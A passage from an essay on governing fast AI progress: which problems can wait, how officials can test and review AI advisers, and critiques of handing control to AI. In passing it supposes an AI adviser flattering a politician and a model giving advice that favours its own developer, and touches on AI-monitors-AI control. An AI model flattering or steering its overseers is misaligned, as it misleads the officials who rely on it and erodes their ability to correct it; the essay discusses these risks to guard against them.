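| Dividing up other star systems | Yes, if nobody launches probes | A temporary ban would leave the choice open |
| Preventing people from seizing power with AI | No | The winners would control the later, better AI |
| Setting rules for autonomous weapons | No | Countries are already creating precedents |
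| A US-Chinese agreement to share power | No | A country that had already won would have little reason to share |

The last case depends on uncertainty about who will win. Until that is known, each side may prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything. Once one side has won, it would have to give up a great deal under the same bargain and would get nothing in return.

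Whether a problem can wait also depends on the pace of progress. Suppose trustworthy AI advice becomes available during the fast period, and a dangerous new weapon appears ten progress-years later. At the ordinary pace, governments would have ten calendar years to use the advice. At a ratio of 10, they would have one, which is too short for a treaty that takes two years to negotiate. Finnveden's cap of 5 would give them exactly two years.

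Early work can also change who receives the advice and what kind of advice they get. Terms of office last for years and finding new leaders takes years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may already hold their posts. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to decide in advance whether an AI adviser should flatter a politician, help with their narrow personal interests or challenge their assumptions.

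### What people must still understand, accept and control

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard from *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a day to greet another tree. Better advice does not make a minister read faster. An AI adviser writing at the speed of GPT-6 Astra produces in one hour what an adult needs nine hours to read. A summary solves that problem, but the AI then decides what the minister will not see. The Business Times reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to understand, and therefore to control, even a perfectly aligned system. That would cap AI's ability, not just its rate of improvement.

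Some delays make decisions legitimate. Hearings let people object before a law applies to them, and appeals let the losing side argue its case again. Shulman observes that democracies survive because rival factions expect to do better by following the rules than by breaking them. A party might stop expecting this if it lost every argument in one afternoon to an AI system that its opponents had chosen. Governments could safely automate the search for evidence long before they could safely shorten public debate about it.

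Learning whether to trust an AI adviser also takes calendar time. Shulman gives the example of a government that asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and receives advice that favours OpenAI. Officials could test an adviser on forecasts, and a hundred results would usually be enough to distinguish one that is right 90 per cent of the time from one that is right 80 per cent. They could score forecasts about next week within days, but a forecast of what a law will do in two years takes two years to check, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times.

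Shulman expects leaders to rely on AI systems that their allies have built or audited. This could make each leader more willing to accept unwelcome facts, but opposing parties might then argue about whose adviser to believe. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that leaders already choose human advisers partly for their loyalty, and leaders may choose AI advisers the same way.

Officials could also lose the final say in practice while still holding it in law. A department could check for this by adding 20 deliberately flawed recommendations to every thousand and counting how many its officials reject. If they approve 18 of the 20, their review provides little control. Correcting that would mean giving them more time for each case, which would lose some of the speed gained from AI.

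Critics use the word "handoverism" for plans that end with AI systems in charge. Zvi argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies know the public does not want this but have no better plan for superintelligence. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to receive reports on how far companies have automated AI development. The AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak reject a handover. Barak would keep people in control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems. That approach requires a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.
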